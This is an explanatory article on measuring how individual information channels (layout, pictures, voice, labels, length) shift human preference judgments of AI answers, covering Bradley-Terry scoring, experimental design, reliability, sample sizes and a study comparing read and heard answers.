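# Switching evaluator information channels on and off in AI preference judgments

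## What human raters see when they compare AI answers

A preference judgment is a person's choice between two answers to the same prompt, or the difference between the ratings the person gives them. Developers use these judgments to rank AI models and to train them. The person judging, called the rater, has only what is shown on a screen or played through headphones. This includes the words of each answer and perhaps headings, a picture, a synthetic voice, links to sources, a working program or the name of the model that wrote the answer. Each kind of information that can be separated from the rest is an information channel. A channel ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one channel and keeps everything else the same, and the channel effect is the resulting change in preference. It matters whether raters chose an answer for its advice or for its layout, because training makes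 a model more likely to produce the kind of answer they preferred.

### From one vote to a trained model

The best-known public source of preference judgments is Chatbot Arena, a free website that the research organisation LMSYS launched in 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) presents it as an open platform for crowdsourced comparison, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how visitors use it. A visitor types a prompt, the platform picks two models, and their answers appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so it withholds the author label channel but leaves wording, length and formatting visible.

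Companies that train models rely more on paid raters than on passing visitors. Some studies also replace the buttons with a scale. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) gave each rater a slider from 1 (terrible) to 100 (perfect) and hid the number so that one rating would not anchor the next. The gap between two slider positions is also a preference judgment, and it shows how strongly the rater preferred one answer to the other.

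Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these judgments into a training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference judgments and use them to train a reward model, typically a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Finally, the instruction-following model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Raters take no part in this last step. Their votes affect it only through the reward model's scores, which can carry any effect an information channel had on the votes into the finished system.

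RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and many of the comparisons come from a machine judge, a language model that stands in for the human rater. Lambert reports that machine-made preference data performs about as well as human data in academic work, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

### Scores and win rates

Both leaderboards and reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer (or every AI model) a score *s* and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

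P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score has meaning only relative to the others.

A reward model produces the two scores, one for the chosen answer and one for the rejected answer. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. This penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

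Leaderboards often report scores on the Elo scale from chess. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1 (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026), so a model that leads by D points has a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). A lead of 100 points means a win rate of about 64%, and a lead of 264 points means about 82%, or odds of roughly 4.6 to 1.

Such a percentage depends on how the analyst counts the votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* counts a tie as half a win for each side and drops every "both are bad" vote. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the 1.26 million votes that Chen and colleagues analysed. A win rate can therefore be 82% even when many raters found neither answer acceptable.

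The formula also omits why an answer won. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that a preference label records a comparison made in a particular situation and does not directly measure the quality of the output. They focus on the rater's stress and fatigue, but the point applies equally to what the rater could see.

### The channels a rater may receive

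A rater may receive any of the following about an answer:

- the words themselves, with their number, their tone and the order of the points;
- formatting and page layout, such as headings, bullet points, bold type and tables;
- pictures, diagrams or video, beside the text or in its place;
- sound, above all a voice with its own pace and warmth;
- sources, in the form of citations, quotations and links;
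- means of checking by use, such as a program that runs or the result of a test;
- a label that names the author as a particular model, a company or a human being;
- other information around the answer, such as the model's displayed reasoning or the time it took to reply.

Lambert prints two answers to the question of how to sleep better that differ in both presentation and content. The first is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark bedroom. The second has a title, a stated goal with a small joke in it, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list of daily habits, a closing rule in bold and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. The two share some advice, but the longer one adds more, such as getting morning light and getting out of bed when sleep will not come.

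Suppose a chat service delivers the longer answer with a diagram of the body clock, reads it aloud in a calm voice, links to a sleep clinic, attaches a small bedtime calculator, and puts a familiar company's name at the top. A rater who presses "better" is responding to the answer and all of these additions with a single click.

A little algebra shows why more clicks do not help. Assume, as a simplification, that each channel adds its own amount to the score difference:

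sA − sB = (words) + (formatting) + (picture) + (voice) + (sources) + (calculator) + (label)

If 82% of raters prefer the elaborate answer, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the total score difference between the two answers at about 1.52. All of that difference could come from the advice, or it could equally come from the layout and voice, with the extra words counting slightly against the answer. Ten thousand more votes on the same pair would make the total more precise but wouldn't show how much each feature contributed. This is a practical concern because Lambert lists long-windedness and formatting habits among the known biases in preference data.

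### Four kinds of evidence about a channel

Researchers have four ways to pull the sum apart, and discussions of "what raters like" often treat their results as interchangeable.

Removing a channel changes what raters see without changing the answers. For example, one group of raters sees the sleep answer with the company's name and another sees it without, while the prompt, both answers, the instructions and all the other channels stay the same. If the groups' judgments differ by more than those of two groups shown identical information would, the name caused the difference. Researchers use experimental design and statistics to determine how much more is enough.

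Re-rendering presents the same words in another form. Broukhim and colleagues converted written answers from an existing collection of conversations to speech and randomly assigned raters to read or listen. The preceding conversation also stayed the same, but listeners heard a voice, lost the visual layout, and had to hear each clip to the end before replaying it, while readers set their own pace. A difference between the two groups therefore reflects the combined effect of these changes and can't be attributed to the voice alone.

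In a counterfactual edit, the researcher changes one feature of an answer and compares the new version with the original. The prompt, the way answers are presented, and as much of the rest of the answer as possible stay the same. Removing the headings from the sleep answer leaves every recommendation in place and is nearly equivalent to removing a channel. Halving the answer's length keeps the channel of words but changes the words in it, and usually removes some of the advice. An experiment on length has to account for that lost advice before researchers can interpret its result as a preference for long answers.

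Regression on logged votes requires no intervention. The analyst looks for features associated with winning in votes that people have already cast, controlling for other recorded features. For example, Chen and colleagues compared votes on the same pair of unchanged models at different dates and found that the share of "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among decisive votes in 2024, the stronger model's share showed no trend. They could check the prompt's language, its difficulty and the length of the answers because the log includes those features. It doesn't include the text of prompts or answers, so nobody could use it alone to tell a well-laid-out answer from a plain one. Although regression can control only for recorded features, it draws on more votes than any laboratory could pay for, from people asking their own questions.

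### A precursor from music competitions

Psychologists used channel removal to study judgments of human performers well before chatbots existed. In *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance*, Chia-Jung Tsay (2013) showed people six-second clips of the three finalists in each of ten international classical music competitions and asked them to pick the winner. In one experiment, 185 people with little or no experience of classical music received sound alone, silent video, or video with sound. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. People picked the winner 46.4% of the time with silent video, 28.8% with sound alone, and 35.4% with video and sound. Professional musicians did no better with the sound. Yet when people could choose which kind of recording to judge from, and could earn money for a correct guess, 58.5% chose sound alone.

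Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018), in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, repeated the experiment with nine of the ten sets of clips and found the same pattern, but weaker. Their second experiment used other six-second excerpts and paired the winner with the runner-up. Their third paired winners with competitors eliminated in earlier rounds, to make the difference in playing easier to notice. Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez (2026), in *When eyes outvote ears*, reviewed this literature and ran a new test with violinists who played the same passage under similar camera work.

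| Experiment | Participants | Silent video | Sound only | Both | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay, novices | 185 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 35.4% | 33.3% |
| Tsay, professional musicians | 103 | 47.0% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 33.3% |
| Mehr and colleagues, Tsay's clips | 375 | 38.7% | 29.7% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
| Mehr and colleagues, new excerpts in pairs | 300 | 51.1% | 44.6% | 42.6% | 50% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winners against early losers | 150 | 45.2% | 68.4% | 63.6% | 50% |
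| Vogt and colleagues, matched violin clips | 104 | 50.5% | 35.1% | 38.0% | 33.3% |

When the gap in playing quality was wide, the result reversed, with listeners doing well and silent viewers doing no better than chance. The size and even the direction of a channel effect therefore depend on which pairs the experimenter picks. The effect also depends on what other information the rater has. Tsay's novices scored 13 points above chance with silent video alone, but adding video to the sound raised their score by less than 7 points.

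In all these experiments, the "correct" answer is the jury's choice, and juries watch the players as well as hear them. Success with silent video therefore shows that visible cues correlate with juries' verdicts, not that viewers can see who played better. Most comparisons of AI answers don't have even a jury's verdict to check against, so an experimenter can measure how much a channel changes the votes without knowing whether it shifts them towards the better answer.

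Mehr and colleagues also noted that Tsay's clips varied visually. Some showed the performer's hands and others hid them, and camera movement and dress differed too. They predicted that the effect would disappear in clips from the same performances chosen to control for such differences. Vogt and colleagues used matched clips from other competitions and again found an advantage for silent video, though they used only four competitions and showed each participant only two sets of clips per condition. Camera work and choice of piece are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but nobody has yet isolated the visible cue responsible for it.

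## How to switch a channel off and measure the effect

Researchers who compare AI answers have more control than those who studied music competitions, because software can delete a diagram or a company's name without changing the rest of the text. Most of the work in a channel ablation is keeping everything else the same.

Suppose two answers explain how to tie a bowline knot. Answer A has clearer instructions, and answer B has clearer pictures. Raters who see both the text and the pictures tend to prefer B, and the researchers want to know how much each contributes to that preference.

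### Choosing pairs and building the views

As in the music experiments, the result depends on which pairs the researchers choose. Pairs that differ sharply in one channel make its effect easier to detect, but they may not represent ordinary answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, the researchers generated two answers to each of 100 past queries from each participant, one with access to personal memories and one without. They ranked the pairs by how much the memories changed the answer, and each participant judged only their top 15. This is a sensible way to study memory where it matters, but the resulting percentages don't apply to everyday queries.

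Choosing pairs for their large effect in a pilot is also risky. Extreme results are partly luck, so the effect will usually shrink when researchers measure it again, even if nothing has changed. In a follow-up to their speech experiment, Broukhim and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing prompts at even intervals along the range of earlier disagreement between readers and listeners.

The next step is to build the views. A view is everything a rater receives about the two answers, and two views should differ in only one channel. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *LLMAdBench*, which studied advertisements inside chatbot answers. They showed the same question, answer and advertisement with and without a "Sponsored" marker. They also moved the advertisement among four positions in the answer, but allowed small changes to its wording so that it would read naturally, which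 makes the effect of position slightly harder to isolate than the effect of the marker.

Pictures are harder to remove than labels because the text may refer to them. If answer B includes the words "pull the end through, as in the second photo", a rater who sees no photo may mark the answer down for being confusing. Researchers can leave such pairs out or rewrite the sentence. The new sentence has to appear in every view, including those that keep the photo, so that the wording doesn't change along with the picture. Researchers also need to decide in advance whether captions and labels inside a diagram count as text or as part of the picture.

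Deleting a picture also shortens the page, moves whatever comes below it and can make the answer look broken. A grey box of the same size marked "image unavailable" keeps the layout constant, but it looks like a fault and may lose the answer votes. Using three views is safer: one with the real picture, one with a bland picture of the same size (such as a plain photograph of a rope) and one with no picture. The difference between the first two views measures the effect of what the picture shows, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of having a picture at all. The same approach works for author labels, where "Model A" can stand in for a company's name.

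Before any rater sees the views, the researchers check that the words are still identical. A program can compare written answers character by character. Speech needs an extra step because a synthetic voice can skip or mispronounce a word. When Broukhim and colleagues tested several voices, they transcribed every clip, compared the transcripts with those of the original voice, and had people verify any deviations.

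### Assigning raters and collecting judgments

In a between-rater design, different people see different views. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, though chance differences remain. In the speech experiment, for example, 60% of the readers had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 44% of the listeners. Broukhim and colleagues added education to their analysis and found the same effects of reading and listening.

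In a within-rater design, the same person judges the same pair in more than one view. This removes differences in taste between groups, so it usually needs fewer people. The main risk is carry-over, where what a rater saw in one view influences their judgment in the next. Someone who has studied the pictures of a bowline can't forget them when reading the instructions alone. Randomising the order of the views doesn't fully solve this, because seeing the pictures first may help with the text more than reading the text first helps with the pictures. Waiting several days between views helps, as does a rotation in which every rater uses every view but never judges the same pair twice. Carry-over is less of a problem with a machine judge, because researchers can start each judgment afresh.

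The order of answers within a view also matters. Broukhim and colleagues presented answers one after the other and found that raters favoured the second, in both text and speech. Counterbalancing puts each answer first for half the raters in every view, so the bias cancels in the average, although it still makes individual judgments noisier. Counterbalancing is also necessary with machine judges. When Ai and colleagues swapped the order of the two versions shown to eight leading language models, even the most stable models changed roughly a quarter of their decisions.

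An analyst can also estimate the order effect directly. The Bradley-Terry model used by Ai and colleagues has one extra term for presentation and another for ties:

P(A wins) = vA·e^δ / (vA·e^δ + vB + ν·√(vA·vB·e^δ))

Here vA and vB are the strengths of the two versions, δ is the advantage of appearing as "Version A", and ν controls how often raters declare a tie. If the versions are equally strong and nobody declares a tie, a δ of 0.2 gives Version A 55% of the votes. Without counterbalancing, a researcher could mistake this advantage for a channel effect.

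Raters can also take longer with one view than another. In the speech experiment, listeners averaged 136 seconds per trial and readers 79. A company deciding whether to add speech to its product can leave this difference in place, because it wants the effect of speech as people will use it. A researcher who wants the effect of the voice alone has to equalise the time, perhaps by revealing the text at speaking speed, though this makes reading less natural. Adjusting for time in the analysis is a poor substitute because the view itself changes how long raters take, so the adjustment can remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

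Collecting both a choice and a rating for each answer is useful, and raters also need a way to declare a tie. If removing the pictures makes two answers look alike, many raters who had a preference will no longer have one, and dropping ties from the analysis can completely hide this change. Suppose that with pictures, 60 of 100 raters choose B, 30 choose A and 10 declare a tie. Without pictures, 20 choose B, 10 choose A and 70 declare a tie. B gets two thirds of the non-tied votes both times.

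Most experiments also include checks on the raters. One common check pairs a sensible answer with nonsense. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how similar people find AI answers, used another check, which shows raters two identical answers and tests whether they notice. Researchers should also check that raters noticed the channel. Ai and colleagues asked people which version made the advertisement easier to see, and asked separately which version they preferred. Researchers must use the same exclusion rules for every view and should set them before looking at the votes. If one view makes people fail the checks more often, excluding those people can leave groups that are no longer comparable.

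### Do the channels add up?

Suppose separate groups of raters judge the two bowline answers with text only, pictures only or both. These are three of the four combinations in a factorial design, which includes every combination of channels being on or off. The fourth has both channels off. Three channels give eight combinations and seven give 128, so crossing more than two or three channels is impractical for most studies.

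The table shows the invented results. The last column converts each percentage *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which equals the score difference in the Bradley-Terry model. Positive numbers mean B is preferred, and negative numbers mean A is preferred.

| What raters see | Share choosing B | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither text nor pictures | 50% (assumed) | 0 |
| Text only | 35% | −0.62 |
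| Pictures only | 75% | 1.10 |
| Text and pictures | 62% | 0.49 |

If the channels simply add, raters who see both should have log-odds of −0.62 + 1.10 = 0.48, or a share of about 62%. The observed log-odds are 0.49, so the interaction, which is the difference between the observed and predicted values, is only 0.01. Percentages are a poor scale for this test because they can't go above 100. Two channels that each produced 85% alone would each add 35 points to a 50% baseline, for a total of 120%. Adding their log-odds instead gives a prediction of 97%.

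A small interaction in the data doesn't prove that the channels' effects add. With 200 raters in each of the three groups, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about −0.51 to 0.53, and the upper end is nearly as large as the effect of the text. The experiment would be consistent with addition, but also with pictures changing how people read the instructions.

Researchers often want to divide the total of 0.49 between the channels. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, do this by averaging each channel's contribution over every order in which the channels could be added. If the text is added first, it contributes −0.62, and the pictures then contribute 1.11 to bring the total to 0.49. If the pictures are added first, they contribute 1.10, and the text then contributes −0.61. The averages, calculated before rounding, are −0.61 for the text and 1.10 for the pictures,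 which sum to the total.

With two channels, Shapley values split any interaction equally between them. This convention can hide the fact that one channel depends on the other. For example, if a picture only helps people who can also read the explanation, and the explanation doesn't help on its own, each is credited with half of the joint benefit. It therefore makes sense to report the interaction next to the Shapley values.

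The calculation also assumes that raters who see neither channel choose B half the time. This is reasonable if they can't tell the answers apart and the order is counterbalanced. It fails if they can still see another difference, such as the length of the page or the time each answer took to appear. If such differences led these raters to choose B 55% of the time, the Shapley values would be −0.71 for the text and 1.00 for the pictures. Simple addition would then predict 57% for the full view, so the observed 62% would suggest that the two channels reinforce each other. Researchers can test the assumption by showing some raters placeholders for both the text and the pictures.

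### Average shifts and reversals

The bowline example has only one pair of answers. An experiment with many pairs can measure three things that people easily confuse. The average shift is the mean change in preference across all pairs when the channel is added or removed. A preference reversal occurs when a pair's winner changes. The pair-specific effect is the change in preference for one pair, which may be far from the average.

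Suppose that, across 100 pairs, removing the pictures raises B's share from 40% to 60% in half the pairs and lowers it from 60% to 40% in the other half. The average shift is zero, but the preferred option changes in every pair. If removing a different channel lowers B's share from 70% to 60% in all 100 pairs, the average shift is 10 points, but the preferred option never changes. A report that gives only the average would hide the effect of the pictures.

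The average is meaningful only if A and B each refer to the same kind of answer throughout, for example if B is always the answer with better pictures. If the researchers assign the letters at random, the changes will tend to cancel out regardless of the channel's effect.

A mixed model estimates both the average and the variation around it. For rater *j* judging pair *i*, one version is:

preference = α + a_i + r_j + (β + b_i) × view + error

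The preference is B's rating minus A's, and the view is 0 without the channel and 1 with it. The term a_i accounts for pairs in which one answer is better in any view, and r_j accounts for raters who tend to favor A or B. The average shift is β, and the random slope b_i is the difference between pair *i*'s shift and that average. The standard deviation of the random slopes measures how much the channel effect varies between pairs. The model estimates this variation separately from sampling error, which would make the observed changes differ between pairs even if the true effects were identical. Broukhim and colleagues used a similar model to compare reading with listening, and found no clear average shift but substantial variation between prompts.

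### The noise floor

Some winners will change just because different people are voting, even when the view stays the same. A count of reversals is easy to explain, but it includes these changes. The noise floor measures this effect by how often two groups who see exactly the same thing agree on the winner.

Two panels can often disagree even when the channel has no effect. Suppose 60% of all possible raters prefer B in a pair. A panel of nine randomly chosen raters has a 73% chance of picking B by majority. Two such panels agree only 61% of the time, so the winner changes in 39% of comparisons. With panels of 101, agreement rises to about 96%.

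Researchers can estimate the floor from real data by splitting the raters of one view into two random halves, comparing the halves' winners, and repeating the split many times. If agreement between views is clearly below this floor, that is evidence of a channel effect. However, half-panels are noisier than full panels because they have fewer raters. For the same 60% pair, two panels of five agree 57% of the time, compared with 61% for two panels of nine. A floor estimated from half-panels is therefore too low for a comparison of full panels and can hide a real effect. The comparison is fair when both calculations use groups of the same size.

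A within-rater experiment needs a different baseline, because the same person may change their mind. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Agreement was 74% when the original preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. The sample is small, but if a third of such choices changed after an experimenter removed a channel, there would be little reason to attribute the changes to the removal.

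Raters may have consistent tastes and still disagree with one another. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* asked people to rate how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then repeated some pairs later with the order reversed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, though one point is a generous allowance on a five-point scale. Agreement between different people was much weaker. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.37 for overall similarity. Judging similarity may also be easier than choosing a favourite, so raters may be less consistent when they judge preference.

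### Averaging over several raters

Adding raters makes the average rating of an answer more dependable. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. For a single rater, it is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers, and not from differences between raters or random error. If this share is ρ (rho), the reliability of an average over *k* raters is:

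k × ρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.25, averaging nine raters gives a reliability of 2.25 / 3 = 0.75. Three raters give 0.50, and reaching 0.90 takes 27. The accuracy ratings in a medical evaluation, *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, match the formula, with a reliability of 0.250 for one rater and 0.500 for the average of three. For relevance, three raters reached only 0.353, and the evaluation treats model comparisons on that measure as provisional.

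Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of ICC with different assumptions, so a paper needs to specify which one it uses. Readers should also check how varied the answers were, because adding a few terrible ones will raise the ICC without making closely matched answers any easier to judge.

A reliability figure may also describe aggregate scores rather than individual pairs. Ai and colleagues split their conversations into random halves and compared the resulting scores for the four advertisement positions. For overall preference, reliability was 0.975 with the sponsor label and 0.966 without it. However, their 18,576 judgments work out to one per comparison for each of six questions. That is enough to estimate which position people prefer on average, but one vote can't establish whether the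 preference within a particular pair reversed when the label appeared.

### How many judgments are enough?

Suppose 50% of raters choose B without a channel and 55% choose it with the channel. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the number of judgments needed in each view is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

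The two views together therefore need about 3,120 independent judgments. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) examines the simpler problem of testing whether raters prefer one model to another. A 90% chance of detecting a preference requires n ≈ 2.63 / δ² judgments, where δ is the distance between the true share favoring one model and an even split. A true share of 55% gives a δ of 0.05 and requires about 1,050 judgments. A channel ablation needs more because it compares two estimated shares, each with its own error. Detecting a change from 50% to 55% at the same 90% level takes about 2,090 judgments per view, or four times as many in total.

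Lee applied the formula to public votes from Chatbot Arena. In six of 34 model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the winner got no more than 60% of those votes. The typical margin in these six was 7.2 percentage points, which requires about 506 judgments. Close contests were also common among models that write code and in a collection of image preferences, where they made up 14.2% of 5,016 comparisons. Most of the Arena pairs had much larger margins, and the median pair needed only 26 judgments. But channel ablations often look for small differences, so the close contests are a better guide to how many judgments an ablation needs.

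These figures are a best case because they exclude ties. In Arena, the median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs and 21.1% in close pairs. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side reduced the margins further, and smaller margins require more judgments.

The figures also assume that judgments are independent. Lee found that this was nearly true of prompts in Arena, where almost every vote on a pair of models came from a different prompt. But an ablation reuses the same pairs and usually asks each rater for many judgments. If each rater gives 20 judgments with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each view then needs about 3,040 judgments instead of 1,560, which takes 152 raters.

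For the same number of judgments, adding pairs makes the estimate of the average shift in ratings more precise than adding raters to each pair. The squared standard error is approximately τ²/m + 2σ²/(mk), where *m* is the number of pairs, *k* is the number of raters per pair in each view, τ is the standard deviation of the pair-specific effects and σ is the standard deviation of individual judgments. If τ is 10 points and σ is 30 (again, invented figures), 100 pairs with nine raters per pair in each view give a standard error of 1.7 points. Doubling the raters reduces it to 1.4, while doubling the pairs reduces it to 1.2. Extra raters help more when the aim is to identify which pairs reversed.

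Changing the mix of prompts may sometimes help. Lee proved that when the preference is spread evenly over many kinds of prompt, no way of distributing votes does substantially better than sampling prompts in proportion to how common they are. In MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, concentrating on the most informative prompts raised the average chance of detection slightly, from 6.7% to 8.1%. Lee also argues that fixed question sets make differences easier to detect because results vary less from prompt to prompt, but the evidence is mixed. Variation between prompts was about 1.5 times greater in Arena than in MT-Bench, but the typical margin in MT-Bench was slightly smaller, and MT-Bench had only 15 pairs of models.

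Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments to estimate the margin. In one example, a share of 56% in a pilot of 50 leads to a target of 731 judgments. But with only 50 judgments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 70%, so the required number could be anywhere from 66 to many thousands. A pilot can rule out a very large effect and reveal problems with the views, but it is safer to base the sample size on the smallest effect that would matter.

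### Showing that a channel makes little difference

Non-significant results are often summarized as proof that a channel doesn't matter. Lee argues that many such results come from studies with too few judgments. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes a better test for showing that a difference is negligible. Researchers first choose bounds within which an effect would be too small to matter, such as 5 percentage points in either direction. They then run two tests, one to rule out an effect above the upper bound and one to rule out an effect below the lower bound. If both succeed, the views are equivalent within those bounds. For both to succeed, the 90% confidence interval has to lie entirely between the bounds.

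Suppose 60% of raters choose B without the pictures and 61% choose it with them. The conclusion depends on how many people voted:

| Judgments per view | 90% confidence interval for the difference | Conclusion with bounds of ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −7.0 to 9.0 points | Inconclusive |
| 2,000 | −1.5 to 3.5 points | Equivalent |
| 20,000 | 0.2 to 1.8 points | Equivalent, with a small but detectable difference |

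The result of an equivalence test depends on its bounds. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting them in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest. For a leaderboard, this might be the smallest change that would alter the ranking of two models. This effect is harder to choose for training data, because an optimisation algorithm may exploit even a small preference if it is consistent. Broukhim and colleagues, comparing different voices, set the bounds at the size of the difference between text and speech, so "equivalent" there means only that two voices differed by less than text and speech did.

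An equivalence test of the average shift can also miss changes in individual pairs. In the earlier example of 100 pairs whose changes cancelled out, a large enough experiment would find the two views equivalent even though the winner changed in every pair. A researcher who wants to claim that a channel rarely affects the outcome also needs to test how much its effect varies between pairs, or compare the number of reversals with the noise floor.

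## Hearing an answer instead of reading it

Voice assistants often read out text that a language model wrote for the screen. Developers often build preference data for speech by running written answers through a speech synthesiser. Both practices assume that people want the same things from an answer whether they hear it or read it. Re-rendering tests this assumption because it keeps the words and changes only how raters receive them.

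In an early test, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024, *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*) chose 80 prompts that someone might give a voice assistant, generated answers with GPT-4 and converted them to speech. Raters either read or heard each answer and scored it from 0 to 2 on six criteria.

| Criterion | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
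| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Only the last three differences were statistically significant. Low scores for length nearly always meant that the answer was too long, and low scores for information nearly always meant that it contained too much. Scores on the first three criteria were so close to the maximum that the test had little chance of finding a difference.

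Cho and colleagues then collected about 20,000 preference judgments from people who could only listen, and used them to adapt two small open models, OLMo and Falcon. With the best combination of training and prompting, listeners preferred the adapted model's answer or declared a tie in 76.2% of comparisons. OLMo's average answer shrank from 211 words to 96, but Falcon's grew from 45 to 51. At 160 words a minute, OLMo's original answers took about 79 seconds to hear and Falcon's took 17, so listeners may dislike long spoken answers without wanting every answer shortened.

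### The same hundred pairs, read or heard

The first test scored answers one at a time, so it could not show whether speech changes which of two answers people prefer. Broukhim and colleagues designed their experiment to find out. They took 100 pairs of answers from PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. A quarter of the pairs came from the 10% of conversations where the two answers differed most in length, by at least 449 characters. They converted every answer to speech with Kokoro, an open speech synthesiser, using the same neutral female voice.

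The researchers recruited 106 people, of whom 94 (48 readers and 46 listeners) passed the attention check. Each judged up to 20 pairs, which gave every answer roughly nine ratings in each form. Listeners still read the conversation that came before the answers, which became important in a follow-up.

| Measure | Reading | Listening |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating gap when raters chose a winner | 41.7 | 27.9 |
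| Median rating gap when raters chose a winner | 34.0 | 20.0 |
| Mean rating gap when raters declared a tie | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Rating points added by the same increase in length | 4.92 | 3.52 |
| Reliability of one rater | .241 | .312 |
| Reliability of the average over all raters | .738 | .806 |

Readers and listeners differed most clearly in how far apart they rated the two answers. When they named a winner, readers had rated the answers about 42 points apart on the 100-point slider, and listeners about 28 points apart. Broukhim and colleagues describe this as a narrower decision threshold, meaning that listeners need less of a difference to pick a winner. But an average gap isn't a threshold, and it could also shrink if listeners used less of the slider. Follow-up analyses on 30 of the prompts count against that explanation. The difference remained after the researchers divided each gap by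 the spread of that rater's own ratings, and listeners declared ties about as often as readers (34% and 36% of the time).

If a developer turning ratings into training labels counted any difference of less than 25 points as a tie, over half of the listeners' declared preferences would become ties, because their median difference was 20 points. Most of the readers' preferences would not. Broukhim and colleagues recommend setting a separate cutoff for audio and for text, or keeping the ratings as they are.

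Listening didn't make the ratings less reliable. The reliability of ratings averaged over all raters was .806 for speech and .738 for text, and the difference was not significant. These figures measure how well a panel separates all 200 answers, not how well it picks the better of two.

### Length and order

Longer answers got higher ratings whether people read or heard them, but the advantage was about 40% larger in text. One likely reason is that a reader can see how long an answer is and skim it, whereas a listener has to hear every word. The researchers didn't edit the answers to change their length, so the advantage in text or audio could come from the extra content. The difference between text and audio is easier to interpret because readers and listeners judged the same answers. But that difference only just reached significance (p = .045), and it varied when the researchers changed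 the voice.

Cho and colleagues' listeners complained about length, but these listeners rated longer answers higher. Both results could hold if extra words help a short answer and hurt a long one. The analysis of the PRISM answers fitted a straight line to length, so it can't show that turning point.

Raters also scored the second answer about 2.6 points higher than the first, with no clear difference between reading and listening. This suggests that the bias comes from presenting the answers one after the other, which text can avoid but speech cannot. Listeners could replay the first clip after hearing the second, and did so in 23% of trials.

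### Did speech change the winners?

For each prompt, Broukhim and colleagues averaged the readers' ratings and the listeners' ratings to find which answer each group rated higher. The two groups favored the same answer on 53 of the 100 prompts, close to the 50 expected by chance. This does not by itself show that speech overturned nearly half of the preferences.

But 53% has to be compared with the noise floor, which is how often raters given the same view agree on the winner. On 30 of the prompts, two random halves of the readers agreed 54.3% of the time on average, and two halves of the listeners 56.4%. Readers therefore agreed with listeners almost as often as with other readers.

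Half-size panels are noisier than full ones, so the comparison isn't quite fair. If the differences in ratings follow a bell curve, doubling the panel size would raise a floor of about 55% to about 59%. That is above 53%, and the floor for all 100 prompts may be higher because the 30 prompts had less reliable ratings than the full hundred. But with only 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval around 53% runs from about 43% to 63%, so the 53% figure alone does not establish that speech changes winners.

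Stronger evidence comes from a mixed model of the ratings, which uses the size of each preference as well as its direction. Ratings shifted by an average of 1.7 points between text and speech, which was not significant. This average is a poor guide to individual pairs, because neither position was reserved for a particular kind of answer, such as the longer one, so shifts in opposite directions would tend to cancel out.

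The model fitted significantly better when the effect of speech could vary from prompt to prompt (p < .001). The standard deviation of these pair-specific effects was 12.93 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, speech moved roughly a third of the pairs by more than 13 points in either direction, and the median pair by about 9 points. The median shift in the raw data was larger, at 13 points, because raw shifts also contain sampling error.

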